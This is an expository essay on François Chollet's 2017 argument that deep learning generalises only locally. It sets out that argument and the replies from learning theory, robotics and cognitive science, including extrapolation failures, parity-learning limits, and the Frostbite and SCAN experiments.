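# Chollet's critique of deep learning's limits on generalisation, and the replies from robotics and cognitive science

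## What it means for a learning system to generalise

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. A program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is of little use if it works only on the photographs it was trained on. Deep learning, currently the most successful way to build such programs, trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error on examples. Researchers have long disputed how far the resulting systems generalise and how much data they need to do so.

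François Chollet, one of the best-known critics of deep learning, created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, in 2015, and later ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests of adaptation to new tasks. In 2017, in the first edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argued that deep networks achieve only "local generalisation", to inputs close to their training data, while people are capable of "extreme generalisation", to situations unlike any they have met. Cognitive scientists made closely related arguments in the same years, as did researchers in developmental robotics, a field that builds robots meant to acquire skills gradually, as infants do. These roboticists also complained about networks losing an old skill while learning a new one.

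### A function with adjustable weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. To classify a picture, a programmer turns it into a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and reads the output as a list of scores, one for each possible label. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Changing the weights changes the network's outputs.

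Training starts from random weights, so the network's first outputs are useless. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Chollet and Watson's *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025) illustrates this with a single weight, which gives a loss of 0.5 when set to 0.3. Raising the weight to 0.35 increases the loss to 0.6, and lowering it to 0.25 reduces the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down.

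Trying out every weight like this would take far too long in a network with millions or billions of them, so the program uses gradient descent instead. A small change in any weight makes a small, predictable change in the loss, so calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to all the weights at once (the gradient). The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with another batch, many thousands of times.

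This procedure uses only the training examples. The loss measures error on them, and the network's behaviour on any other input is a by-product of training.

### Training data and test data

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a network will generalise. The textbook illustrates this with a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The labels are shuffled, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8. The training loss still falls, because a network with enough weights can memorise the examples even though no rule connects the images to their labels. Its performance on new examples never improves.

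Researchers hold some data back from training to test how well a system handles examples it hasn't seen. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The first small network in Chollet's textbook gets 98.9% of the training images right and 97.8% of the test images, so its error rate is about twice as high on new digits. Researchers call this gap overfitting. Careful developers also set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between designs, because repeatedly tuning against the test set gradually makes it a less reliable measure of performance on new data.

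The 97.8% is a fair estimate of how the network will do on further digits of the same kind. But the test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the two sets share one distribution, meaning that the same process produced both, with the same frequencies. Chollet and Watson accordingly advise making test data as similar as possible to the data the system will meet in use. This is good engineering, but it also means that the score gives almost no information about inputs of another kind. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, low error on one distribution does not always imply low error on another, because it depends on how the two are related.

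Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from those the system trained on, such as an image of a cow on a beach for a program that has seen cows only in fields. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues (2018) showed that recognition systems that correctly found and labelled cows on Alpine pasture could miss or mislabel them on beaches. To measure the effect in a controlled way, they collected images from twenty camera traps (automatic cameras that photograph passing wildlife), trained systems on images from a few locations, and tested them at the others. The systems performed poorly at the new locations, especially at naming the species.

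A high test score can hide what a network has learned. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, mention image collections in which camels appear only in deserts. A network that recognises the sand will score the same on such a collection as one that recognises the camel, in both training and testing. Only images of camels elsewhere will distinguish the two networks.

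Today's largest models train on much broader data, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that this breadth often helps, but that it sharpens the question of generalisation without removing it, since the inputs a model receives in use still do not exactly follow the training mixture. It is also harder to tell which inputs are new when nobody can read through the training set.

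### Between the examples and beyond them

Interpolation means estimating an answer for an input between known examples. If a child was 115 centimetres tall at six and 127 at eight, 121 is a sensible guess for seven. Extrapolation means estimating an answer for an input outside their range. Continuing the same rate of growth to age thirty gives a height of 2.59 metres, which is far too tall.

It is easy to see what lies between two examples when the input is a single number, but much harder when it is an image. The pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits, for instance, is usually a smudge that isn't a digit. Anyone who claims that networks "only interpolate" therefore has to explain what they interpolate between and in what space, and researchers have disagreed about this.

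Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a system needs to reach a given skill. Someone who plays a card game decently after three hands is more sample-efficient than a program that needs a million. Chollet's example in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017) is a moon rocket. He argues that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while engineers who know physics would need one or a few. This is a thought experiment, and the comparison leaves out the engineers' years of schooling.

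An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In the standard example, described in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice. The attacker applies gradient descent to the pixels instead of the weights, changing each pixel by a tiny amount in whatever direction raises the score for the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to networks being too close to linear. If the output responds to each pixel roughly in proportion, thousands of imperceptible changes that all push it the same way add up to a large effect. Theoretical work on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional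 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Adversarial examples, unlike the cow on the beach, would not turn up by accident in ordinary photography. They show that an input can be extremely close to a familiar one, by any measure a person would use, and still get a wildly wrong answer.

### A network fitted to a parabola

A small example shows what happens beyond the edge of the data. Suppose someone trains a network of ReLU units on the rule y = x², using only inputs from −2 to 2. Each unit contributes a straight line with one bend, so the network as a whole draws a chain of straight pieces, and training determines where the bends go. Inside the range, the chain can follow the curve very closely. Beyond 2, there are no examples to train another bend, so the last piece continues in a straight line. The curve has a slope of 4 at x = 2, so the last piece roughly follows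 the line 4x − 4, and at x = 10 the network returns about 36 when the correct answer is 100.

Adding more pieces does not help. The table uses the simplest version, in which the pieces have equal width and each joins two points on the curve.

| Pieces between −2 and 2 | Largest error inside the range | Slope of the last piece | Output at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 3.5 | 32 |
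| 40 | 0.0025 | 3.9 | 35.2 |
| 400 | 0.000025 | 3.99 | 35.92 |

As the network is given more pieces, its error between −2 and 2 shrinks towards zero. With 400 pieces, it would look perfect to anyone who tested it on fresh inputs in that range. At x = 10, its output levels off at 36.

Trained networks behave much like this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to the same curve on inputs from −3 to 3. With the size of the network fixed, going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so nearly all of the improvement came from better placement of the bends. They also trained a network of 64 GELU units, which are standard in many language models and similar to ReLU units but smoother. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000. Xu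 and colleagues had already proved, for an idealised two-layer ReLU network of infinite width, that the output approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments, the output of ordinary networks did so almost immediately outside the range of the training data.

The same geometry partly explains why deep learning needs so much data. If ten pieces are enough to fit a curve with one input, an equally fine grid needs a hundred pieces for two inputs and ten billion for ten, and the network needs examples to place them all. Real data is far from filling such a grid evenly, which is one reason deep learning works at all.

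This is a toy case, and the dispute is over how closely it resembles real systems. One good reason for doubt is that the failure depends on the rule. The same kind of network trained on y = |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, continues it correctly far outside the training range, provided that range includes the corner. Changing the network can also help. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs continues a parabola well, though a four-layer one does not. So networks can extrapolate when their building blocks suit the rule, but a sceptic will reply that somebody had to know the rule to choose the blocks.

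Not all networks extrapolate linearly. Rocha and colleagues point to work by Kang and others on networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, whose outputs tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. That constant is roughly the best single guess the network could make without using the input. This is still a failure, though it looks milder, and it is not what linear extrapolation would produce.

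Nothing in the examples makes 100 the right answer, because infinitely many curves match x² everywhere between −2 and 2 and differ from it outside that range. A person who looks at the points and says "100" is relying on a preference for simple formulas and a memory of learning about squares at school. Anyone comparing people with networks has to decide how to treat that prior knowledge, and the critics and their opponents decide differently.

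The most practical objection is that a wide enough training range may make failures outside it matter little. A network trained on inputs from −1,000 to 1,000 would get x = 10 nearly right by interpolation, without having grasped squaring. Similarly, if a system's training data covers enough of what people write, photograph and do, perhaps most of the problems people bring to it fall inside its range. Chollet's position is that the world keeps producing situations outside any range, however wide, and that intelligence is for coping with them.

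## 2017: Chollet's argument in Deep Learning with Python

Chollet set out that position in the last chapter of his textbook's first edition, which Manning published in December 2017, and in two blog posts adapted from the chapter and dated May of that year. He was writing for engineers who had spent eight chapters learning to build networks. In the opening chapter, *What is deep learning?* (Manning, 2017), he credits the technology with near-human image classification and speech recognition, better machine translation and superhuman play at the board game Go. He objected to the conclusions people were drawing from these successes, not to the technology itself.

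### The crumpled ball of paper

Chollet starts by describing neural networks geometrically. A network's input is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the training set is a cloud of 60,000 points. Each layer moves all the points at once. Multiplying by the weights rotates, stretches or skews the cloud, adding a constant shifts it, and the ReLU step flattens part of it by setting negative coordinates to zero.

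Chollet illustrates this with a crumpled ball of paper, an image he and Watson describe most fully in *Mathematical building blocks*, a chapter of the third edition. Someone lays a red sheet on a blue one and crumples the two into a ball. The ball represents the input data, and each sheet represents one class, such as photographs of cats or photographs of dogs. The network has to uncrumple the ball until the two sheets are separate, and each layer is like one movement of the fingers. A sheet is still a two-dimensional surface when it is crumpled in three dimensions. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and Chollet assumes that natural data lie on manifolds inside much larger spaces.

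Folding makes this possible. If layers only multiplied and added, any number of them would be equivalent to one. Applying W₁x + b₁, then multiplying by W₂ and adding b₂, gives (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is still one multiplication and one addition. ReLU units prevent this. Suppose the data are points on a line, red between −1 and 1 and blue elsewhere. No single cut separates the colours. But ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the distance from zero, so two units can fold the line in half, and a single cut at 1 then separates the colours.

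Gradient descent can only choose these movements if small changes in the weights have small effects, so every movement must be gradual. Chollet infers that the whole transformation must be continuous. The fingers can fold and stretch the paper but cannot tear it, so points that start very close together end up close together.

### From the paper ball to the limits

In the Keras Blog post on limitations, the argument runs as follows:

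1. A deep network is a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations from one space to another.
2. Such a chain can learn a task only if a continuous transformation from inputs to correct answers exists and training can find it, and only if the training data sample the inputs and answers densely.
3. Most programs do not meet these conditions. For most tasks, either no network of practical size solves the task, or one exists but training cannot find it, or nobody has suitable data.
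4. More layers and more data therefore relieve some of the symptoms without removing the cause.

From this he concludes that reasoning tasks are out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...". His examples are programming, applying the scientific method, long-term planning and algorithmic manipulation of data. He repeated the core of the argument in *Future of AI*, a chapter of the third edition (2025), where he wrote that making models four or five orders of magnitude larger had brought no progress on these problems.

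Chollet's argument depends mostly on step 3, which he asserts more than he argues for. In it he gives three reasons a network can fail at a task, but he does not show which of them applies to programming or to science.

The paper ball also explains why Chollet expects networks to fail suddenly on unfamiliar inputs. The training examples determine where the fingers move the paper. A point off the paper moves too, but no example has constrained where it goes. Chollet calls this local generalisation, and in the 2017 post he says the mapping stops making sense if new inputs differ "even slightly" from the training data. He argues that people also build abstract models of their situation, themselves and other people, and use them to work out what would happen in cases they have never met. They can picture a horse wearing jeans, or plan what they would do after winning the lottery. He calls adapting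 in this way, with little or no new data, extreme generalisation. The 2017 text has only these two grades, and he later added broad generalisation between them.

### The examples

Chollet pairs the moon rocket, which illustrates the need for data, with a network that controls a human body and has to learn to cross a city. The network would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and in a new city it would have to relearn most of what it knew. TOPBOTS, an AI news site, reported a fuller version from his talk at the conference AI By The Bay. In supervised learning, people would have to collect a huge number of traffic situations and label each one "stop" or "move". In reinforcement learning, the network would try actions and receive a score, and the deaths would happen during these attempts. This is a thought experiment, and people do not learn to cross roads from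 nothing, since most have parents who warn them about cars.

Chollet supposes a dataset of hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions by product managers, each paired with the source code that engineers wrote to meet it. He says that even with this data nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code. He adds that learning just to sort a list is "tremendously difficult" for a deep network.

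The other examples concern perception. He takes the panda that a network labelled a gibbon as evidence of a deep difference between a network's mapping and human perception. Image captioning is his main example of why people shouldn't read understanding into a model. When a network captions a picture well, people assume it understands the picture, but then a slightly unusual picture gets an absurd caption. Soon after the book came out, a TOPBOTS interviewer recalled a picture of two giraffes facing opposite ways, which a network had captioned as a giant bird standing in the forest. Chollet said that such systems match textures and other low-level features to the statistics of language. He predicted that a network would label a leopard-print sofa a leopard even if its training data included ordinary sofas.

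These examples do not all support the same claim. Sorting is about whether training can find a procedure, and the rocket is about the number of trials. Chollet also makes a third claim, that deep learning models are "very limited in what they can represent". *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes the three, explaining that a proof that a network can approximate a function does not show that training will find the right weights, and puts no limit on the gap between training error and error on new data.

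### What a network can represent

In 1989 mathematicians proved several versions of the universal approximation theorem, which *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) credits to Hornik and colleagues, Cybenko, and Funahashi. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

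that stays within ε of f everywhere in K. Here A and C are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is the units' nonlinear function, which may be a ReLU but not a polynomial. The region has to be bounded, so the theorem does not help the parabola network at x = 10 if its builder fitted it only between −2 and 2. It also puts no limit on the width of the hidden layer.

Chollet's claim is consistent with the theorem only if it is about network size. The blog post limits the claim to "practically-sized" networks. The printed sentence, which an anonymous reader copied out in *Reading Chollet*, omits this qualifier, so it is wrong for any task that amounts to a continuous function on a bounded range. The third edition restores the qualifier with "of reasonable size". This narrower claim has some theoretical support, because the hardest continuous functions require networks that grow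 exponentially.

Continuity is less of a restriction than it sounds. A program's output can jump suddenly from one input to the next, but digital inputs have gaps between them, and a continuous function can move from one answer to another within a gap. For example, whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s changes with every added 1. A network can compute this by adding up the bits and passing the total through a zigzag function that is high at odd numbers and low at even ones.

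Sorting is also easy for a network to represent. The larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), and the smaller is a − ReLU(a − b), so a few units can put any two numbers in order. A well-known arrangement of 19 such comparisons sorts any eight numbers. An engineer could set these weights by hand, without any training, and the network would sort numbers of any size exactly.

It would not sort nine numbers, though. A short sorting program handles a list of any length because it contains a loop, while a plain network has a fixed number of layers and stops after a fixed number of steps. This is the strongest form of Chollet's point about representation, but it is weaker for recurrent networks. In his second post, *The future of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017), he notes that these networks have slightly fewer limitations because they apply the same transformation repeatedly.

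The limits of what a network can represent don't separate local from extreme generalisation either. *Meta-Learning and Universality* applies the universal approximation theorem to learning itself, by treating a small set of examples as part of the input. Given the examples and a new case, the network returns an answer for that case. With enough units it can approximate any such learning procedure, so a network with suitable weights could in principle learn a new task from a handful of examples.

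Some of the firmest sceptics now accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) grants this, but argues that the theorem does not show that anyone can learn, or even specify, the right function for a complex system.

### What training can find

Chollet's claim about training has better support. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested training on strings of bits in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, which appeared in March, a few months before his posts. They picked a hidden subset of the positions at random and trained a network to tell whether the number of 1s in those positions was odd or even. The network had one hidden layer with ten ReLU units per bit, easily enough to represent every rule of this kind. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits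 it did no better than guessing.

This happens because the gradient contains almost no information about which rule is correct. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about a billion, and each defines a different rule. Any two rules give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct subset scores no better than any other wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across the possible rules is at most G²/|H|, where |H| is the number of rules and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With a billion rules, the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is correct. The bound holds for any architecture, so deeper or wider networks do not help. For this family of problems, the result comes close to proving step 4 of Chollet's argument.

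The examples were enough to identify the rule. Each one is an equation in arithmetic where only odd and even matter, so 30 independent examples determine the 30 unknowns, and the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations finds them almost instantly. The network could also represent the rule, but gradient descent did not find it.

Malach and Yehudai (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a more general limit. Gradient descent can teach a deep network a function only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. Deep networks therefore cannot efficiently learn some functions that they can easily represent, because efficient shallow networks cannot approximate those functions even weakly.

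Several opposing results show how much depends on the set-up. Random parities are hard because nobody knows the subset of bits in advance. A recurrent network can learn the rule if it always covers every bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on groups of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. Networks that received only the final answer made no progress once the groups were large enough, even with 20,000 training steps. Networks that also received the correct slope for each image learned much faster, with only 2,500 steps. The architecture was equally capable in both cases, but the feedback during training differed.

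*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) contains a result that is even harder to reconcile with Chollet's general claim. If some algorithm can learn a family of functions on bit strings in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, then it is possible to construct a network of polynomial size that learns the family by stochastic gradient descent from a polynomial number of examples. This does not contradict the parity proof, which concerns a gradient averaged over all inputs and received with a tiny error. The construction has little practical use because someone has to build the network for the purpose, but it rules out any blanket statement that gradient descent cannot learn most learnable programs.

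The panda misclassification, too, is largely a result of training. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that deep networks can represent functions that resist adversarial changes, but that ordinary training does not require them to learn such functions. When they trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so Chollet's contrast with human perception partly holds.

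None of this shows that programming or science resembles a random parity, and Chollet gave no argument that either does. Random parities are hard to learn because a nearly correct rule does no better than chance, whereas a nearly correct program often passes some of its tests.

### How much data it takes

The answer depends on what "dense" means. It has to mean dense on the sheet of paper, among images that look like digits, rather than in the whole space of inputs. Even if each pixel of an MNIST image could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. The training set contains a tiny fraction of them, yet the small network in Chollet's textbook classifies nearly all new digits correctly. How much data a task needs then depends on how large and how tangled its sheet is. In 2017 Chollet had no measurement of this for driving, launching rockets or writing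 software, so his figure for rocket launches is a guess.

A general result supports Chollet's argument. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved that algorithms that learn from sampled points, which include all the usual ways of training a network, cannot in general match the accuracy that approximation theory shows is possible for networks of a given size.

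A network can sometimes represent a function that it cannot learn from the available data. For example, three ReLU units can exactly represent a function that is zero everywhere except for one narrow spike. If the data are 1,000 evenly spaced samples between 0 and 1, and a spike 0.0005 wide falls between two of them, the function is zero at every sample. No algorithm that sees only these samples can find the spike.

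This is a worst case. Few natural tasks have answers confined to narrow spikes, and we can infer little about the functions people care about from a result that covers every function a network can represent. Data is also easy to produce for some tasks. Engineers who know the physics of a rocket can simulate a million launches and train a network on those, although the knowledge in the simulator comes from the engineers.

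The data claim is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's boldest conclusion, that deep learning could not learn to program "no matter how much data" it had. According to step 2, a dense enough sample is sufficient whenever a learnable continuous mapping exists, so if programming only lacked data, more data would eventually solve it. His conclusion therefore needs another reason. Either training cannot find the mapping, or software is so varied that no collection could ever be dense enough. The second is the more plausible reading of his example, in which millions of descriptions and programs are still too few, but it depends on a fact about software that he had no way of measuring.

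### Bodies and understanding

Chollet also argued, independently of his geometric claims, that human understanding of images, sounds and language rests on people's sensory and motor experience as "embodied earthly creatures". A network trained on labelled examples has no such experience. It learns to map data to human concepts on those particular examples, and he compared the result to a dim image in a mirror. He said people are tempted to see more in it because of theory of mind, the human habit of attributing beliefs and intentions to other things, which also makes a rock with a smiley face seem happy.

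This idea goes back to his earlier work in developmental robotics. He told TOPBOTS that he moved to applied work because robotics "doesn't really pay the bills". In the same interview, he said that a child understands sofas through this kind of grounding. She knows what a sofa is for, so a leopard pattern does not mislead her.

Either argument could be right without the other. A robot whose network trained on its own movements would have bodily experience, but the network would still be a chain of continuous transformations, so steps 1 to 4 would still apply. A program could in principle sort lists or prove theorems without a body. So giving networks bodies is not enough if Chollet is right about geometry, and the limits on programming and mathematics do not follow from the argument about bodies alone.

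### Models as programs

Chollet's remedy was to make models more like computer programs. The second post, which he calls "completely speculative", starts from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. In his account, most of its apparent intelligence came from search procedures that programmers had written by hand, and the networks only judged positions and moves. He wanted future systems to learn the search and the reasoning as well. A model could use loops, branches, variables, long-term storage and sorting operations, alongside network layers for perception and intuition, whereas a recurrent network has a single fixed loop.

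One way to get there is program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible programs until it finds one that fits the given examples. For the parabola, suppose the examples are 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and the search tries short formulas first. It rejects x and x + 1, then x + x, which fits the first example but gives 6 for the second. The formula x·x fits both. At x = 10 it returns 100, where the ReLU network levelled off at 36. Two examples were enough because somebody had supplied useful prior knowledge by making the search favour short formulas and including multiplication among its building blocks.

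Searching for programs is hard because the number of candidates grows so quickly with length. With ten building blocks to choose from at each step, there are ten million programs of seven steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. Gradient descent does not help, because a plus sign in a formula cannot be changed gradually into a times sign. Chollet suggested methods that do not need gradients, such as genetic algorithms, which keep and vary the most successful candidates.

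Chollet also wanted learning to guide the search. In the DeepMath project, he and his colleagues had already trained networks to predict which known results would help a theorem-proving program. Without such guidance, the number of combinations quickly overwhelms these programs.

In the last part of his proposal, Chollet described a system that would store general versions of routines it had written for several tasks in a shared library, as software engineers do, and build later programs from them. He thought this would lead to extreme generalisation, because a new task would need only a little data to select and combine existing parts. He compared this to people picking up a new video game quickly because they have played many others. He did not demonstrate that such a library would develop useful abstractions on its own, and this part of the plan had the least evidence in 2017.

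### What he predicted

Chollet's claims about particular tasks are easier to check than his claims about understanding. The table includes the ones he made in talks and interviews around the time of publication, and one from December 2017 that the psychologist Gary Marcus used as an epigraph in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*.

| Chollet's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can train a deep learning model to turn a product description into working code, even with millions of examples | A trained network that does so for products it has not seen |
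| Scientific reasoning, long-term planning and algorithmic tasks are out of reach with any amount of data | Networks that solve new problems of these kinds |
| Scaling up current techniques will not bring the generality of the human mind | Broad gains on unfamiliar tasks from larger models and more data alone |
| Believable dialogue, human-level translation between arbitrary languages and human-level language understanding will remain elusive "for a long time" | Systems that reach these levels within a few years |
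| Vision and speech reached diminishing returns in 2016–2017 | Large further gains from deep learning in either field |
| No network can read captchas (the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots) with arbitrary new distortions | A network that copes with distortions chosen after its training |
| Networks with added loops and other programming elements will be far more tractable and useful than generating source code directly | Systems that write ordinary source code and overtake the hybrids |

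The opening chapter is more hopeful than the final one. In it, Chollet mentions early attempts to apply deep learning to formal reasoning and says that, if they succeed, deep learning may one day assist people in science and software development. He also expected AI to help scientists make discoveries "from genomics to mathematics" in the long run. Although he was sceptical about progress over the next decade and about the methods of the time, his long-term forecast was close to that of the enthusiasts.

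The phrase "current deep learning techniques" is therefore important, and Chollet did not define it precisely. It clearly covers a single pass through a network trained on labelled examples. A network that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is harder to classify. Its success would count against the prediction that programming was out of reach, but the system would also combine learning with search, much as he recommended in the second post.

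## 2016 to 2018: cognitive scientists make the same charge

Chollet illustrated his claim about data with an imaginary moon rocket, but cognitive scientists used real tasks, with counts of the hours and examples needed to learn them. More than a year before his posts, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) set machine learning two challenges in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*: to learn a new handwritten character from one example, and to learn the Atari video game Frostbite about as fast as a person does. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article in 2017 with 27 commentaries.

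Their main distinction is between recognising patterns and building models. A system that recognises patterns learns which features go with which labels or scores. A system that builds a model learns how something works, and can use that to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They thought deep learning mostly recognised patterns, while people mostly build models.

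### One letter, one example

MNIST has 6,000 training images of each digit, and by 2012 the best networks misread only 0.2% of the test digits, close to the human rate. But a person can learn an unfamiliar letter from a single drawing, then recognise it in someone else's handwriting, write it, divide it into strokes and invent more letters in the style of the same alphabet.

Lake and two colleagues had tested the recognition part in 2015, using characters from the world's alphabets. After practice on five alphabets, about 150 characters, the best networks misidentified 23% of the new characters, while people misidentified 4%. After practice on thirty alphabets, the networks still made two to three times as many errors as people.

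The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning, matched people after practising on five alphabets. It treats a character as a small program for moving a pen, assembled from a library of basic movements and rules for joining strokes. Given one image, the model looks for the program most likely to have produced it. Running that program again with a little random variation gives a new example of the same character. This is close to the remedy Chollet proposed a year later, and it has the same weak point. The designers knew that people make characters with strokes, and they built that into the model. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the model did not learn some of its most useful structure from the practice alphabets.

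### Two hours of Frostbite

In Frostbite, the player hops between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo, and the player has to finish the igloo and get inside before time runs out, while avoiding birds and bears.

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on this one. For each screen, it estimates the points that will follow each possible move and makes the move with the highest estimate. DeepMind trained a new network for every game on 200 million frames, about 924 hours of play. The professional gamer who set the human scores had about two hours on each game.

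| Player | Time on Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 1.5% |
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN of 2016 | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN of 2016 | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN of 2016 | 231 hours | 46% |
| Tomer Ullman, co-author | about 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum, co-author | at most 20 minutes | 155% |

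The last two rows are informal results, each from one session of up to five minutes, after the player had watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The professional's figure is an average over thirty sessions. The two players were also researchers who had been thinking about Frostbite, so they were not typical beginners. Even if their scores were much lower, the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours of play would remain.

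Lake and colleagues thought the difference in flexibility mattered as much as the difference in speed. They listed other goals a Frostbite player might adopt, such as catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend narrowly enough not to embarrass them. The DQN stores only an estimate of the points each move will earn, which is little help with either goal, so it would need retraining. A player who understands that white floes build the igloo and that bears are deadly can use that knowledge to plan for either goal.

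### What people bring to a new game

The article calls what people start with "start-up software". One part is intuitive physics. By about two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. By about six months, they expect liquids to behave differently from solids. Another part is intuitive psychology, the expectation that other people and animals have goals and pursue them efficiently. Someone watching an expert play Frostbite can infer from the expert's detours that birds are dangerous, without losing a life to one.

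On top of these, people build causal models of the particular task. In Frostbite, they work out that jumping on a floe changes its colour, and that the colour change adds to the igloo. They assemble such models from familiar parts, and having learned similar things before makes them better at learning.

The infant research shows that these abilities appear early. The idea that they explain why people learn Frostbite so fast was a conjecture, and the article includes no experiment that removed the abilities to measure how much slower people learned.

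A reviewer objected that people and the DQN were not doing the same task, since a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. They took no position on whether the start-up software is innate or learned, which makes their view easier to defend but leaves open whether a network could acquire the same software from enough prior training.

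The early evidence on prior training was mixed. Another team had trained one network to imitate expert networks on 13 Atari games, with about 18.5 hours of play on each. On new games, it needed one or two million frames to reach the scores that an untrained DQN reached in four or five million. That was still roughly five to nine hours of play, while Lake and colleagues estimated that a person needed a few minutes.

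They doubted that much more data would close the gap. Evolution produced the human starting point by trying out different brain structures over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a structure an engineer has already chosen. So training might never find the right representations, however much data was used. Like Chollet's argument from continuity, this gives a reason to expect trouble but no way to calculate how much data would be too little.

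### A verb that the network had met only once removed

People can also combine familiar parts in new ways without practice. Anyone who learns that "to dax" is a verb understands "dax twice" immediately. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain this ability, now usually called compositional generalisation. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) tested this claim with an experiment that anyone could rerun.

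Lake and Baroni invented a small command language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network reads a command and must output the matching sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which were then the standard tool for translation, and varied which commands they held back for testing.

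| What the training left out | Best accuracy on those commands |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

One command in the last of these tests was "jump opposite left and run twice". The training data included "jump" on its own thousands of times, with the answer JUMP, and "walk opposite left and run twice", with the answer LTURN LTURN WALK RUN RUN. Replacing WALK with JUMP gives the correct output, LTURN LTURN JUMP RUN RUN. The network that did best across the whole study got this command wrong in its typical run, along with every other combination containing "jump" except "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". The answers to those two begin with a plain JUMP, as in the one-word exercise,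 and continue with actions from other commands.

Lake and Baroni found the cause by measuring the similarity between the network's internal codes for different commands, where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction. The code for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest code to "jump" was that for "run", at 0.15. The network had never grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over.

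"Turn left" did much better because its action, LTURN, appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". Even there, the network made errors we would not expect from a person. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

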